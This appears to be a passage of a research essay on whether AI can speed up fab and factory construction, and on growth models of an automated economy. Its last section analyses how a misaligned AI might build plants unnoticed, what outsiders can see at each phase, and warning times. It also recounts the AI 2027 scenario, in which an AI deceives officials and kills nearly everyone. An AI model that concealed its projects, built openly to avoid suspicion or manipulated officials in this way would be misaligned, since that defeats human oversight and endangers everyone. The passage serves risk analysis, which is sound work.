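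AI can't necessarily fix an organisational delay, because it can write a better plan in a day but can't supply a thousand experienced pipefitters. The engineer does account for this kind of delay, since his saving of three to six months would close between a third and two-thirds of the nine-month gap. It is hard to say how much more time AI could recover while people do the manual work.

Robots have probably advanced faster than he assumed. A humanoid has already packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines, although he considers it extremely unlikely that ordinary human research will produce capable humanoids within ten years. His employer also plans to use humanoids. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Announces 'Autonomous Fab' with Humanoids* (2026) describes a video in which a wheeled robot brings parts to a faulty machine and a humanoid inspects it.

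The video shows only a roadmap, and the Mercedes-Benz robot's error rate would be far too high for maintaining chipmaking machines, so he may well be right that robots will add little inside a working fab for some years. His argument is weaker for construction sites, where robots could save more time. In the fast copy, they would save seven months on the building alone.

He also lists five findings that would change his mind:

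| Finding | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| AI predicts yield accurately without wafer runs | Algorithms have cut the number of experiments for single steps, mostly in simulations |
| AI helps ASML go from about 65 to more than 200 EUV machines a year within two years | ASML may reach about 110 in 2028, driven by demand |
| AI finds a way to make full-strength concrete in hours | Some special cements reach structural strength in three hours, at a higher price |
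| AI finds a replacement for EUV that factories can soon make in large numbers | A new machine would need its own suppliers, tests and ramp-up |
| Automation has removed the need for physical trials in another complex industry | Chipmakers skip many trials by copying a proven process, but someone had to run them first |

The finding about concrete is a poor test of his view, because concrete rarely delays a fab for long. ASML's output is a better test, but his threshold of tripling it in two years is very high. A company could fall well short of that and still grow much faster than his estimate implies.

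His estimate is reasonable for cognitive automation over two or three years, but much less convincing for full automation or over a decade.

The best published counterarguments don't address the engineer's numbers directly. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that AI capable of cognitive work could also do physical work, because the machinery it would need is relatively straightforward to build. On this view, he can't assume very fast AI researchers and still expect robots to be developed at the pace of human research.

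AI could bring this about by improving the simulations used to train robots, according to an argument published with *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*. Simulations are still too unrealistic to train robots for many tasks that involve handling objects. Improving them takes mostly programming and physics, so AI could contribute a great deal before it can do every human job. This is a strong reply to his ten-year assumption, but it doesn't change his figures for the next two to three years much, since manufacturers would still have to produce the robots and prove them reliable.

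### Claims of much faster projects

Perhaps the boldest claim for a single project comes from Alex Modon, chief executive of Unlimited Industries, an American start-up that designs and builds industrial plants with AI. He spoke on *Designing the Physical World with AI* (2026), a podcast episode from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to Summify's summary of the episode, *How AI Is Entering the Physical World*, automation could reduce a design cycle of 12 to 18 months to the click of a button, which would produce a complete set of construction documents.

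Even if instant design works, it does not cover permits, machine deliveries, construction or ramp-up. In the chip factory example, AI has already cut design to 2.4 months, so instant design would save at most another 2.4 months. Most of that time is spent waiting for soil tests and suppliers' data. The podcast is not a neutral source, because Andreessen Horowitz has invested in Unlimited.

MCJ's *Our Investment in Unlimited Industries*, by another of the company's investors, makes the more modest claim that Unlimited cut the engineering before construction from six months to a few weeks on an actual project. A saving of about five months is large for that phase, but it would be only 9% of the chip factory's 56 months. The figure also comes from an investor's account of one project, and it measures how much sooner construction could begin, not when the plant was finished.

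Modon expects the larger benefit to come from better designs. In MCJ's *AI-Powered Infrastructure Development with Unlimited Industries*, he says engineering makes up about 15% of the cost of a first plant and 5% or less of a repeated one. But AI can compare thousands of designs where a traditional contractor compares a few, and he thinks this could cut the cost of a $100 million project to $25 million. A simpler plant with fewer parts should also be quicker to build, which the chip factory calculation doesn't include. However, the 75% saving is a prediction, and a cheaper design could take longer to build.

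He also argues, plausibly, that such savings may spread slowly because most big engineering contractors charge by the hour, so software that cuts their hours also cuts their income. Unlimited therefore manages construction itself instead of selling its software to other contractors. Modon expects construction to be fully autonomous within a decade, but he thinks humanoid robots on building sites are a few years off. For a plant approved today, his claims are mainly about design and procurement.

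Claims about how much time AI saves in procurement are often about the buyer's work rather than the delivery time. McKinsey estimates that AI agents can save up to half the time staff spend finding suppliers and up to 30% of the time they spend on contracts. But a power company that took two weeks instead of four to choose a gas turbine in July 2026 would probably still have to wait until about 2031 for delivery.

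## How construction delays limit the growth of an automated economy

A robot factory can make the robots that build and run the next factory. Each round of factories would then have to wait for the previous one, so construction delays would slow the growth of the whole economy. Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that a fully automated economy could still double its physical output in about 14 months. His estimate allows for construction delays but assumes that owners reinvest everything the economy produces. By his figures, delays do fairly little harm once such an economy is running, but much more in the first few years, while today's industry is still switching to making machines.

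### Forethought's three stages

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes this kind of growth in three stages. First, AI directs human workers. Robots then replace the workers, and the robots and their factories could copy themselves about once a year. Eventually, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

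Davidson and Hadshar expect AI-directed human labour alone to raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. They multiply three factors of about 2, 3 and 2, which gives 12. None of the factors looks unreasonably large, but errors in them compound. If each were 1.5, output would rise only about 3.4-fold.

People who lose office jobs to AI could take up manual work. In a country where half of all workers have office jobs, this would double the manual workforce if they all moved. *The AI Industrial Explosion* reports a working week of 40 hours in American construction and 46 in mining, so crews working in shifts could also use the same machines for about four times as long. Those shifts would need about four times as many workers, and the extra workers would be the former office workers. The two gains therefore overlap, and multiplying them in full would overstate the total. Power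 plants already run about 140 of the week's 168 hours, so they have little to gain from longer hours.

Better management seems to offer less. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile produces roughly 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. Binder thinks AI could close about a third of that gap, which would raise average output by about 12%. The rest of the gap comes from things like location, pricing and measurement errors.

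A tenfold gain from human workers within a few years looks too high unless AI also makes the machines much better. Such a gain would require many new plants, and an American chip factory would still take almost four years to build even if AI automated the paperwork.

### How fast machines could copy themselves

Binder models a fully automated economy using the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. He adds data on the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how fast they wear out. He replaces wages with the cost of robots and computing, and assumes that all output goes back into production.

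An invented economy with a single product shows how the calculation works. Each dollar of output uses up 40 cents of materials and energy, and another 10 cents goes on replacing worn-out machines. That leaves 50 cents for expansion. If the economy needs a dollar's worth of machines for each dollar of yearly output, it can grow by 50% a year. For many industries at once, the equation is

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*,

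where *x* lists the output of each industry. *A* contains the inputs they use up, *D* the replacement of worn-out capital, and *B* the buildings and equipment they need per dollar of yearly output. The solution is the fastest growth rate *g* that all industries can keep up together without any of them running short of supplies. Economists call it the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann.

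If plants run day and night with breaks for maintenance, the growth rate *g* is 0.79 a year. Growth compounds continuously, so the doubling time is 0.69/*g* years, or about ten and a half months. Construction would rise from about 5% of output today to almost 20%, and machinery from 1% to 17%.

The result isn't peculiar to American industry. In a coarser comparison of OECD countries, which assumes free labour and today's operating hours, *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives growth rates from 0.39 a year for Germany to 0.68 for France, with the United States at 0.54. The range excludes Britain and Ireland, whose data are unreliable.

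The cost of robots matters more. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot does the work of about four full-time employees because it can work around the clock. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much as he assumes, *g* falls from 0.79 to 0.46 and the doubling time rises to 18 months. In AI Frontiers, he writes that a tenfold cost increase would not affect growth significantly, which understates a drop of two-fifths. An economy that doubles in 18 months would still be growing far faster than any in history.

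### The effect of a delay

These rates assume that a machine starts work the moment it leaves the factory. To show what happens when it doesn't, Binder uses an economy with only one sector. Let *K*(*t*) be the stock of machines at time *t*, *k* the growth rate without delay, and *L* the delay in years. The machines that start work today came from the smaller stock that existed *L* years ago, so

d*K*/d*t* = *k* *K*(*t* − *L*).

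If the stock grows steadily at a rate *g*, it was smaller by a factor of e^(−*gL*) at that time. Putting this into the equation gives

*g* = *k* e^(−*gL*).

The growth rate appears on both sides because a given delay reduces growth more when growth is faster. With *k* = 0.79 and a delay of half a year, the solution is about 0.59. At that rate, the stock half a year ago was about 74.5% of today's, and 74.5% of 0.79 is about 0.59.

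The table compares annual growth rates in this simple case with those for the full economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Doubling times in years are in brackets.

| Delay for structures (years) | One sector, everything waits equally | Full model, only structures wait | Full model, equipment also waits half a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 (0.9) | 0.79 (0.9) | 0.64 (1.1) |
| 0.5 | 0.59 (1.2) | 0.68 (1.0) | 0.58 (1.2) |
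| 1 | 0.49 (1.4) | 0.60 (1.2) | 0.54 (1.3) |
| 2 | 0.37 (1.9) | 0.49 (1.4) | 0.46 (1.5) |

Delays slow growth more in the one-sector economy because they apply to all of its capital. In the full model's middle column, equipment starts work at once and delays apply only to buildings and other structures, which make up about half of the capital by value. When equipment and structures are both delayed by half a year, the full model gives 0.58, almost the same as the simple formula.

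Delays also reduce the benefit of better technology. If a new production method doubled *k* to 1.58, growth would also double without a delay. With a half-year delay, it would rise from 0.59 to 0.97, and with a two-year delay, only from 0.37 to 0.54. Binder's later estimates put the maximum growth rate at 1 to 2 a year for an economy that drops its offices, builds cheaper equipment and uses more robot labour. Delays would reduce that economy's growth by a larger share than they would in a slower-growing one.

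The formula also gives the average delay needed to keep growth slow. With a *k* of 0.79, the delay would have to be 3.2 years to hold growth to 0.30 a year, 21 years to hold it to 0.10, and 109 years to hold it to 0.03, which is close to normal growth today. Binder writes that "no combination of resource constraints or construction lags can close the gap" between his results and most economists' forecasts. He is clearly right, at least about construction delays. Someone who expects slow growth needs another reason, such as incomplete automation or owners who consume most of the output.

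In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, construction delays slow growth less than consumption does. More expensive mining and energy lower the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.70 per year. Average delays of one month for equipment and six months for structures lower it further to 0.59, at which output doubles in 14 months. If people also save and consume as a standard economic model predicts, the rate falls to 0.32, and output doubles in 2.2 years.

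### Construction time and average delay

The six-month delay for structures corresponds to about a year of construction. If a factory takes 12 months to build and crews use the same amount of material each month, the materials sit in the unfinished building for six months on average, ranging from almost a year for the concrete in the foundations to almost no time for the last wall panel. If robot crews built factories in the three to six months that Binder thinks possible, the average delay would be only two or three months. The 14-month doubling time therefore doesn't require record construction speeds, since it assumes about a year of construction and Tesla built its Shanghai factory in about half that time.

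However, using half the construction time as the average delay leaves out the period after construction, when the whole plant is not yet in full production. The fast copy of an American chip factory needs 13 months for the building, about seven to install and test the machines, and about eight for the ramp-up. Materials in the building sit idle for six and a half months on average until it is finished, then about seven more while the machines are installed and tested. If output rises steadily during the ramp-up, that adds the equivalent of four more months, for a total of about 17 and a half months, nearly three times Binder's average for structures. The copied robot factory, with six months of construction and six weeks of ramp-up, has an average delay of less than four months by the same method.

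Design and permitting can take more than a year, but they tie up hardly any steel or machinery. In an economy that grows steadily, managers know they will need more factories next year and can design them and apply for permits now. These steps therefore barely reduce the growth rate, although they delay the first plants of a new kind by their full duration. Order queues are similar, and Binder counts only the three months it takes to make a transformer, not the years a buyer may wait for one.

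Fast growth would also change what people choose to build. Without delays, the model's growth rate is 0.50 a year for an economy that runs on nuclear power and 0.45 for one that runs on solar panels with batteries. But a reactor that takes six years to build ties up its materials for about three years on average, and an economy that doubles every 14 months would grow almost sixfold in those three years. Solar farms take only a year or two to build, so they would probably be the better choice despite their lower growth rate without delays.

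### What Binder assumes about build times

In a later calculation, Binder gives each industry its own delays and gets a growth rate of 0.68 a year, before adding the cost of scarcer resources. Some inputs are measurements, and others are assumptions about what AI would achieve.

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Making a transformer takes 3 months, an aircraft 9–12 and a ship's hull 12 | Today's production times |
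| Officials and regulations cause no delay | Assumption |
| Construction is as fast as the best cases on record | Real records, but he assumes every plant can match them |
| Start-up delays in heavy industry fall to about a third | Assumption |
| Most production cycles also fall to a third | Assumption |
| Concrete, furnace linings, catalysts and chip yield still take time | Physical limits, though their length is partly an estimate |

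Governments control whether officials delay projects. They have waived permits for projects they wanted, but an economy that doubles every year would need such waivers for nearly everything. Construction records are better evidence of how quickly projects can be built, though the owners of the fastest projects usually had a head start. This matters less for an economy that mostly copies its own factories, because nearly every project would start with a proven design.

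The assumption about start-up goes further than the evidence on commissioning. In the earlier example, a 75% cut in debugging only halved the commissioning time. Binder's assumption about production cycles is also optimistic for advanced chips. He starts from 90 days for a wafer to pass through the factory. Cutting that to a third would leave 30 days, little more than the processing itself takes.

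The main result doesn't depend much on the exact delays. If the delay averaged a year for structures and half a year for equipment, which would allow for two-year construction projects, the economy would still double in 1.3 years. The result depends far more on the assumption that robots can do all the work.

### Starting from today's economy

An economy can grow at the maximum rate only if it already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy produces a lot of consumer goods and services but has few machine-tool factories and almost no capable robots. Binder modelled the shift from today's mix to the right one with a simpler, 71-industry version of the tables. In his central case in AI Frontiers, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

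Binder uses electricity to measure progress because everything else needs it and its supply grows slowly. Power generation is already a big industry, so diverting a small share of the rest of the economy's resources can't expand it quickly. Machinery and metals start small compared with what rapid growth requires, and in the model they double within months.

Delays add much more time during this change than they do later. If the economy reinvests up to half of its output, the first doubling of electricity takes 2.6 years without delays, 4.3 years with an average delay of half a year, and 5.8 years with a delay of one year. In both cases the added time is a little over three times the delay. This is probably because some things have to be built in sequence, so their delays add up. The economy needs more machine tools before it can make more turbines and solar panels, and it needs those before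 it can power more factories.

The amount invested at the start matters less. In a simple model, Binder imagines investors setting up a separate robot economy inside the existing one. If they invest 13% of GDP each year, roughly what the United States spends on physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest 0.1%, it doubles in about 12 years. Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 makes the wait only about two and a half times as long, because most of the growth comes from the machines' own output.

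The four-year figure assumes a very well-run transition, in which a planner knows exactly which industries to expand and starts on the first day, and robots can already do every job. Real investors may hold back for fear of building too much, as the makers of gas turbines did. But industry may already have shifted towards robots and machinery by the time full automation is possible, which would save time. Binder mentions both effects but doesn't estimate them.

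### Surges in wartime production

The best historical evidence on fast industrial growth comes from wars. Denain and Rivière compiled several cases in which demand suddenly rose. The table shows the factor by which output grew each year before and during each surge, and the doubling time implied by the growth during the surge.

| Product | Yearly factor before | Yearly factor during | Doubling time during (months) |
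|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 |

Several industries in the table grew faster than Binder's automated economy, with human workers and much worse technology, which is good evidence that factories can multiply quickly when money is no obstacle. But each of these industries took steel, electricity and workers from the rest of the economy, and car makers handed over whole plants. When every industry has to double at once, there is no other part of the economy to take these from. No country's total output doubled every year during the war.

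Synthetic rubber output rose more than fourfold a year, but the industry still took four years to build up because it started from almost nothing. Production of robots able to do most manual work would start from a similarly low level, so it could also take years to build up despite growing quickly. The surge in artillery shell production may be a better guide to what Western governments can achieve without full mobilisation, and it was much slower than the American surges of the 1940s.

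Denain and Rivière also used these cases to project robot production. If demand surged at the end of 2027, similar growth would bring output to 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, two to three times the 5 to 10 million they found plausible after looking at factories and parts.

Finding workers for the new robot factories would be a smaller problem than waiting for the buildings and gears. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's factory in Texas. About 40,000 people could build the plants, and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them.

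### Could chips hold everything back?

An economy-wide average can hide a bottleneck in one product that everything else depends on. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* noted that many people expect chip production to be that bottleneck, but doubted that it would prevent fairly fast growth. Binder, replying as djbinder, said chips make up too small a share of the capital to be the bottleneck in an economy already built for growth, and that making more of them could compensate for long lead times. He was also sceptical of a chip bottleneck during the transition, but said he had not studied it in detail and that his data might hide it within a broader industry category.

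The number of chips the economy would need depends mainly on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. Binder uses a 2020 estimate of the human brain's computing power, which implies that a server with eight AI chips can replace about 130 workers. Replacing the roughly 160 million people who work in the United States would then take about 1.2 million servers, or ten million chips, which chipmakers can already produce. But the plausible range for the estimate covers four orders of magnitude. If the true requirement were a hundred times higher, replacing the same workforce would take a billion chips, and chip production could well determine how fast the economy grows.

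The Samsung engineer's forecast would then matter. The highest growth rate in *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* is 18.2% a year, which doubles leading-edge chip output in a little over four years, compared with 14 months for Binder's whole economy. Chip output would probably grow faster after the two to three years the engineer considers, and efficient AI models would reduce the number of chips needed. Binder accepts that computing costs a thousand times his estimate could slow growth a lot, but he expects falling costs to solve the problem fairly soon.

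In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Denain and Ho argue that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but very little about how difficult particular technologies are to build. They suggest choosing one technology, stating what the AI can do and how many copies of it there are, and then estimating the time or resources needed to build the technology.

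Denain and Ho could think of only one public example, also by Binder. He designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that it could double on a timescale of weeks. His transition model needs about four years for the first doubling of electricity. The two results are compatible because the transition model keeps today's production methods and starts with almost no robots. But they show that the doubling time depends heavily on which plant people decide to build, which can't be determined from a table of industry averages.

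Binder's own work has some of the gaps that Denain and Ho describe. To estimate how far an automated economy could use cheaper, shorter-lived equipment, he relied on rough engineering guesses from the AI model Claude that were not based on measurements. The same kind of detailed study of a chip factory or a gear factory would probably be more useful than another model of the whole economy.

### Doubts about full automation

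The other main objection is that robots may not be able to do all the work. *The AI Industrial Explosion* acknowledges in its fifth part that the earlier calculations assumed labour would be automated. Vasco Grilo made a similar criticism when he reposted Moorhouse's (2026) podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*. He thinks Binder has shown that such growth is possible but has said very little about how likely it is. That is a fair description of the model, which works out what follows from full automation and contains no evidence about when, or whether, it will happen.

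Binder replies in AI Frontiers that automation wouldn't have to be complete. If people still had to do one task in 20, those who now do the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before the economy ran out of workers. This is a strong reply to worries about labour shortages, although the workers would need training and might not want the jobs. But it doesn't address how long each task takes. If the remaining task is on the critical path, such as inspecting every pipe before a robot covers it, each project has to wait for it, however many inspectors there are.

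*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviewed nine arguments against expecting growth about ten times faster than today's, including regulation, the pace of automation and production bottlenecks. Binder argues that regulation and the pace of automation would delay fast growth but not prevent it. Nobody knows whether AI that can do all human cognitive work will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so he considers a few years of slow adoption negligible. He also expects that factories will move to places that allow them and that countries refusing them will fall behind.

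A few years may matter little next to that uncertainty in a forecast of when the economy will be ten times its present size, but they matter much more for predicting what happens just after such AI arrives. By Binder's figures, the first doubling of electricity would take about four years under good management, and slow adoption or government resistance would add to that.

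## What shorter projects mean for stopping a misaligned AI

The first years after such AI arrives are also when people would have the best chance of stopping it if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Some people find slow construction reassuring, because an AI that needs new factories has to wait for them, and factories are hard to hide. Faster projects weaken this argument, but less than one might expect. In the example below, AI shortens the project by a third but the warning people get by only a sixth. A bigger problem is that people may see the factories being built and do nothing.

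### The argument and its premises

The argument concerns an AI that wants to do without people. It has four premises:

1. Such an AI needs chips, electricity and robots that it can maintain and replace by itself.
2. To get them, it needs plants that don't exist yet.
3. Plants take years to build.
4. People can see the plants going up and can stop them in time.

In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026), Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. Robots would have to maintain the power stations, and further growth would require mining quartz, making chips and constructing buildings to house them. An AI that killed everyone before reaching this point would soon lose electricity.

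Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND is more sceptical of the danger, but he also thinks an AI would need to be able to carry on without people. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he lists this among four things an AI would need to cause human extinction. Another is the ability to hide its actions for long enough. If plants take less time to build, the AI doesn't have to avoid discovery for as long.

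Today's AI is far from self-sufficient. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guessed that current AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people. She thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is 50 years. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a robot with human abilities to 100 million or more cheap, easily repaired ones. Cotra doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay automation in the AI industry by more than a couple of years. If Lee is right, even halving construction times would leave people many years of notice.

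AI-accelerated projects mainly weaken the premise that plants take years to build. They also make it harder to stop a plant in time, because people have less time to find out what it is for and agree on what to do. The argument fails completely if the AI needs no new plants, or if people have already built the plants for their own reasons.

### What outsiders can see in each phase

| Phase | What outsiders might notice | What may remain unclear |
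|---|---|---|
| Design | Very little, since the work happens on computers | Whether there is a project at all |
| Permits and orders | Public applications, requests for a grid connection, deposits on machines | Who is behind the buyer, and whether the buyer will go ahead |
| Site work | Cleared land, foundations, deliveries, thousands of workers | What the building is for |
| Commissioning and ramp-up | Power use, heat, finished products | Who controls the plant and what they plan to do with its output |

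Data centres provide the best evidence on how well this works, because outsiders already track them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers combine news, permits and satellite images. An air-quality permit can show how many backup generators a site will have, which indicates its approximate power capacity. Free satellite images show when crews clear the land and finish the roofs. Thermal images from drones help show when a data centre starts running.

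Even so, Epoch AI estimates that its database covered only 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79%. Epoch AI often can't tell which company uses a data centre. It can say much less about a site's future when no permits are available online, especially before construction begins, and a permit waiver would have the same effect.

A data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, shows both the strengths and the limits of satellite images. According to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists, an image from May 2024 already shows two fenced yards and some storage units on the site. The developer, Khazna, announced the project five months later, and until then the yards could have been for almost anything. Khazna said in April 2025 that the steel structures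 were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations. The steel appears to have been nearly complete only around August, though Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

Images like these would make it hard for an AI to lie about progress at a known site. FAS considers them much less suitable for finding unknown sites or following what happens inside a finished building. A robot factory could be especially hard to identify because it might look like any other factory, whereas data centres have cooling equipment, generators and substations that Epoch AI uses to distinguish them from factories and warehouses. Even distinctive shapes can mislead. A round concrete foundation in Iran suggested a nuclear reactor but turned out to be for a hotel.

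Equipment orders can reveal a project earlier than site work does. With today's queues, a company that reserves a gas turbine tells the manufacturer about its plans years ahead. But the manufacturer may not tell anyone else, and with so many data centres under construction, the order would hardly seem suspicious. An AI that bought already-built machines would avoid the wait and give much less notice of its plans.

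Workers on the site are another source of information. Under cognitive automation, a large chip factory would still need thousands of them, and they could talk to journalists or refuse to work. Full automation would remove most of them, but cleared land and trucks would still be visible from above.

### How much warning is left

Warning time runs from when outsiders first notice a project until the plant works. Suppose a plant takes 12 months to design, 24 to build and 12 to ramp up, and outsiders notice it only when building starts. They then have 36 months of warning in a 48-month project. If AI cuts the design to two months and the ramp-up to six, they have 30 months of warning in a 32-month project.

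| Months | Design | Building | Ramp-up | Whole project | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 12 | 24 | 12 | 48 | 36 |
| Faster design | 2 | 24 | 12 | 38 | 36 |
| Faster design and ramp-up | 2 | 24 | 6 | 32 | 30 |
| Robots also halve the building time | 2 | 12 | 6 | 20 | 18 |

Faster design shortens the project by ten months but doesn't reduce the warning time, because it mainly brings the visible part forward. If an AI decided to build in January 2028, outsiders would see the first sign in March 2028 instead of January 2029. The AI would spend less time planning unnoticed, but people would also have less time to prepare laws, inspections and better tests for misalignment before construction started. If the ramp-up were also faster, the plant would be working in September 2030 instead of January 2032.

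Every month that AI saves on building or ramp-up shortens the warning time by a month. Whether this matters depends on how long people need to respond. Suppose investigators take six months to find out what the plant is for, governments take 12 to agree to stop it, and enforcement takes another three. The full response would take 21 months, which is fast enough if the warning time is 36 or 30 months, but too slow if it is 18.

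Even human crews can build some very large sites in less than 21 months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power capacity, though some of these times are forecasts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

The type of plant matters even more. In the earlier estimates, a copied robot factory reaches full output in about eight months, so people would have at most seven and a half months of warning. A copied chip factory takes 29 months, 28 of them after the design. People would have much more time to stop an AI that had to make its own chips than one that only had to make robots.

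The first sign of a new chip factory could be its permit application. Counting from then, the earlier example gives 50 months of warning today, 44 if AI does the paperwork, and 41 if the permits are also waived. To become independent, an AI would also need mines, power stations and suppliers, which would take years to expand even in Binder's well-managed transition.

### A buildup in plain sight

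The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen et al., 2025) describes how people could have years of warning and still not stop the AI. In the version that ends badly, a misaligned AI called Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior American officials. It persuades the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and China's AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both governments then create special economic zones, where AI plans the economy and the usual rules don't apply.

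Companies convert existing factories to make robots, which help build better factories. Agent-5 directs the human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month. The two countries replace their AIs with a joint successor that is also misaligned, and in mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

The rest of the world "watches the buildup in horror", but it continues because investors are making fortunes from it and each government fears falling behind the other. In the scenario, people last have a plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027, before the zones exist. The most useful warning comes two months earlier, when an employee leaks a memo about signs that Agent-5's predecessor is misaligned. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using that model.

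Slower construction would probably not have changed this ending. The AI already waits well over a year after the buildup starts before it attacks, to be sure of winning. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* makes a similar point in reply to Vermeer, that the AI has no need to hurry once people have lost control. Construction delays help only if people can still stop the work.

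In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said he expected superintelligent AI to learn to operate robots very quickly, and thought making enough robots would be more of a bottleneck. A company with such an AI could buy car factories or partner with their owners, and pay millions of people to work in special zones. The AI would watch through the workers' phones and tell them where each part goes, so the company could hire people who know nothing about construction.

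Such coaching would ease the shortage of skilled labour that limits cognitive automation, though beginners would still need practice at jobs such as welding. It would also put millions of potential witnesses inside the zones, but someone who only follows instructions about the next part may have little idea what the finished plant is for. Lee agrees that AI could run a society this way a decade or more before robots can replace people at reasonable cost, but he doubts people would tolerate it.

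The pace in *AI 2027* looks too fast. Its million robots a month is 12 million a year, more than the 5 to 10 million humanoids that Denain and Rivière consider plausible two years later, at the end of 2030. Twelve million simple humanoids would need 24 times as many joint gears as the world makes today. The comparison is inexact because the scenario also counts other kinds of robots and assumes superintelligent managers.

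Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, also doubts that the buildup could be so fast. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he compares it to Willow Run, the American bomber factory of the Second World War, which was making a bomber an hour three years after the government asked Ford to build it. *AI 2027* assumes that superintelligent AI could manage a similar change in one year. Alexander is sceptical, but he says he has only "vague heuristics" to set against his co-authors' research.

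### Would people use the warning?

By contrast, the Samsung engineer who expects AI to have little effect on chip output argues that because construction is slow, new chip factories and equipment orders would give people years of notice, leaving time for safety research and for politics to adapt. Construction times and the wait for ASML's machines support his argument in the case of new chip factories.

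But he was asking whether AI could speed up its own progress by getting more chips, and he accepts that it might improve within a year through better algorithms alone. In *AI 2027*, the AI becomes superintelligent on existing hardware and gains political influence, both before the industrial buildup starts. He also assumes that people would use the extra time well, which *AI 2027* disputes.

People who see a factory may not recognise it as a threat. Alexander points out that an aligned AI would also want to automate the economy quickly, to cure diseases and make people richer. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that an AI is misaligned, and they expect it to build robot factories either way. Seeing a factory then gives them no reason to change that estimate. But if a misaligned AI were ten times as likely as an aligned one to build in secret, finding a hidden factory would raise the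 estimate to 53%. A misaligned AI with public support would therefore be better off building openly.

Even people who recognise the danger may not want to stop the work. Alexander argues that if China were close to superintelligence, a government that delayed automation by more than a year or so would risk "slow-motion national suicide". Cotra expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own production as soon as they can, because that would be faster and cheaper. A dangerous plant could then have wealthy owners and customers who depend on it.

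Outside observation can change what a powerful company does within months. In spring 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's data centre in Memphis, but the available permits covered only 15. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. However, the data centre was already running when the photographs appeared, and it kept running afterwards.

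The American votes against data centres in November 2026 are in some ways more encouraging. Voters objected to local effects, so they didn't have to know anything about an AI's goals to oppose the buildings. People living in a special economic zone might not get a vote.

*AI 2027* is weak evidence that warnings would fail, because its authors chose how people react. Its explanation of why they would fail is still plausible, since profit and rivalry already push companies and governments to build quickly. The engineer's case for years of notice is strongest if a misaligned AI needs new chip factories and lacks government support, and much weaker if people trust the AI or it needs only robots.

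Two proposals would give people a warning without requiring them to guess what a plant is for. Cotra wants researchers to map every step of AI production and track how many people it still needs. She warns that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced or willing helpers could be enough for an AI takeover. Kokotajlo wants AI companies to be more open about their progress. He considers it unacceptable for the public to find out six months later that a company has fully automated its AI research. Prompt disclosure could alert people before anyone starts clearing a site for a plant.
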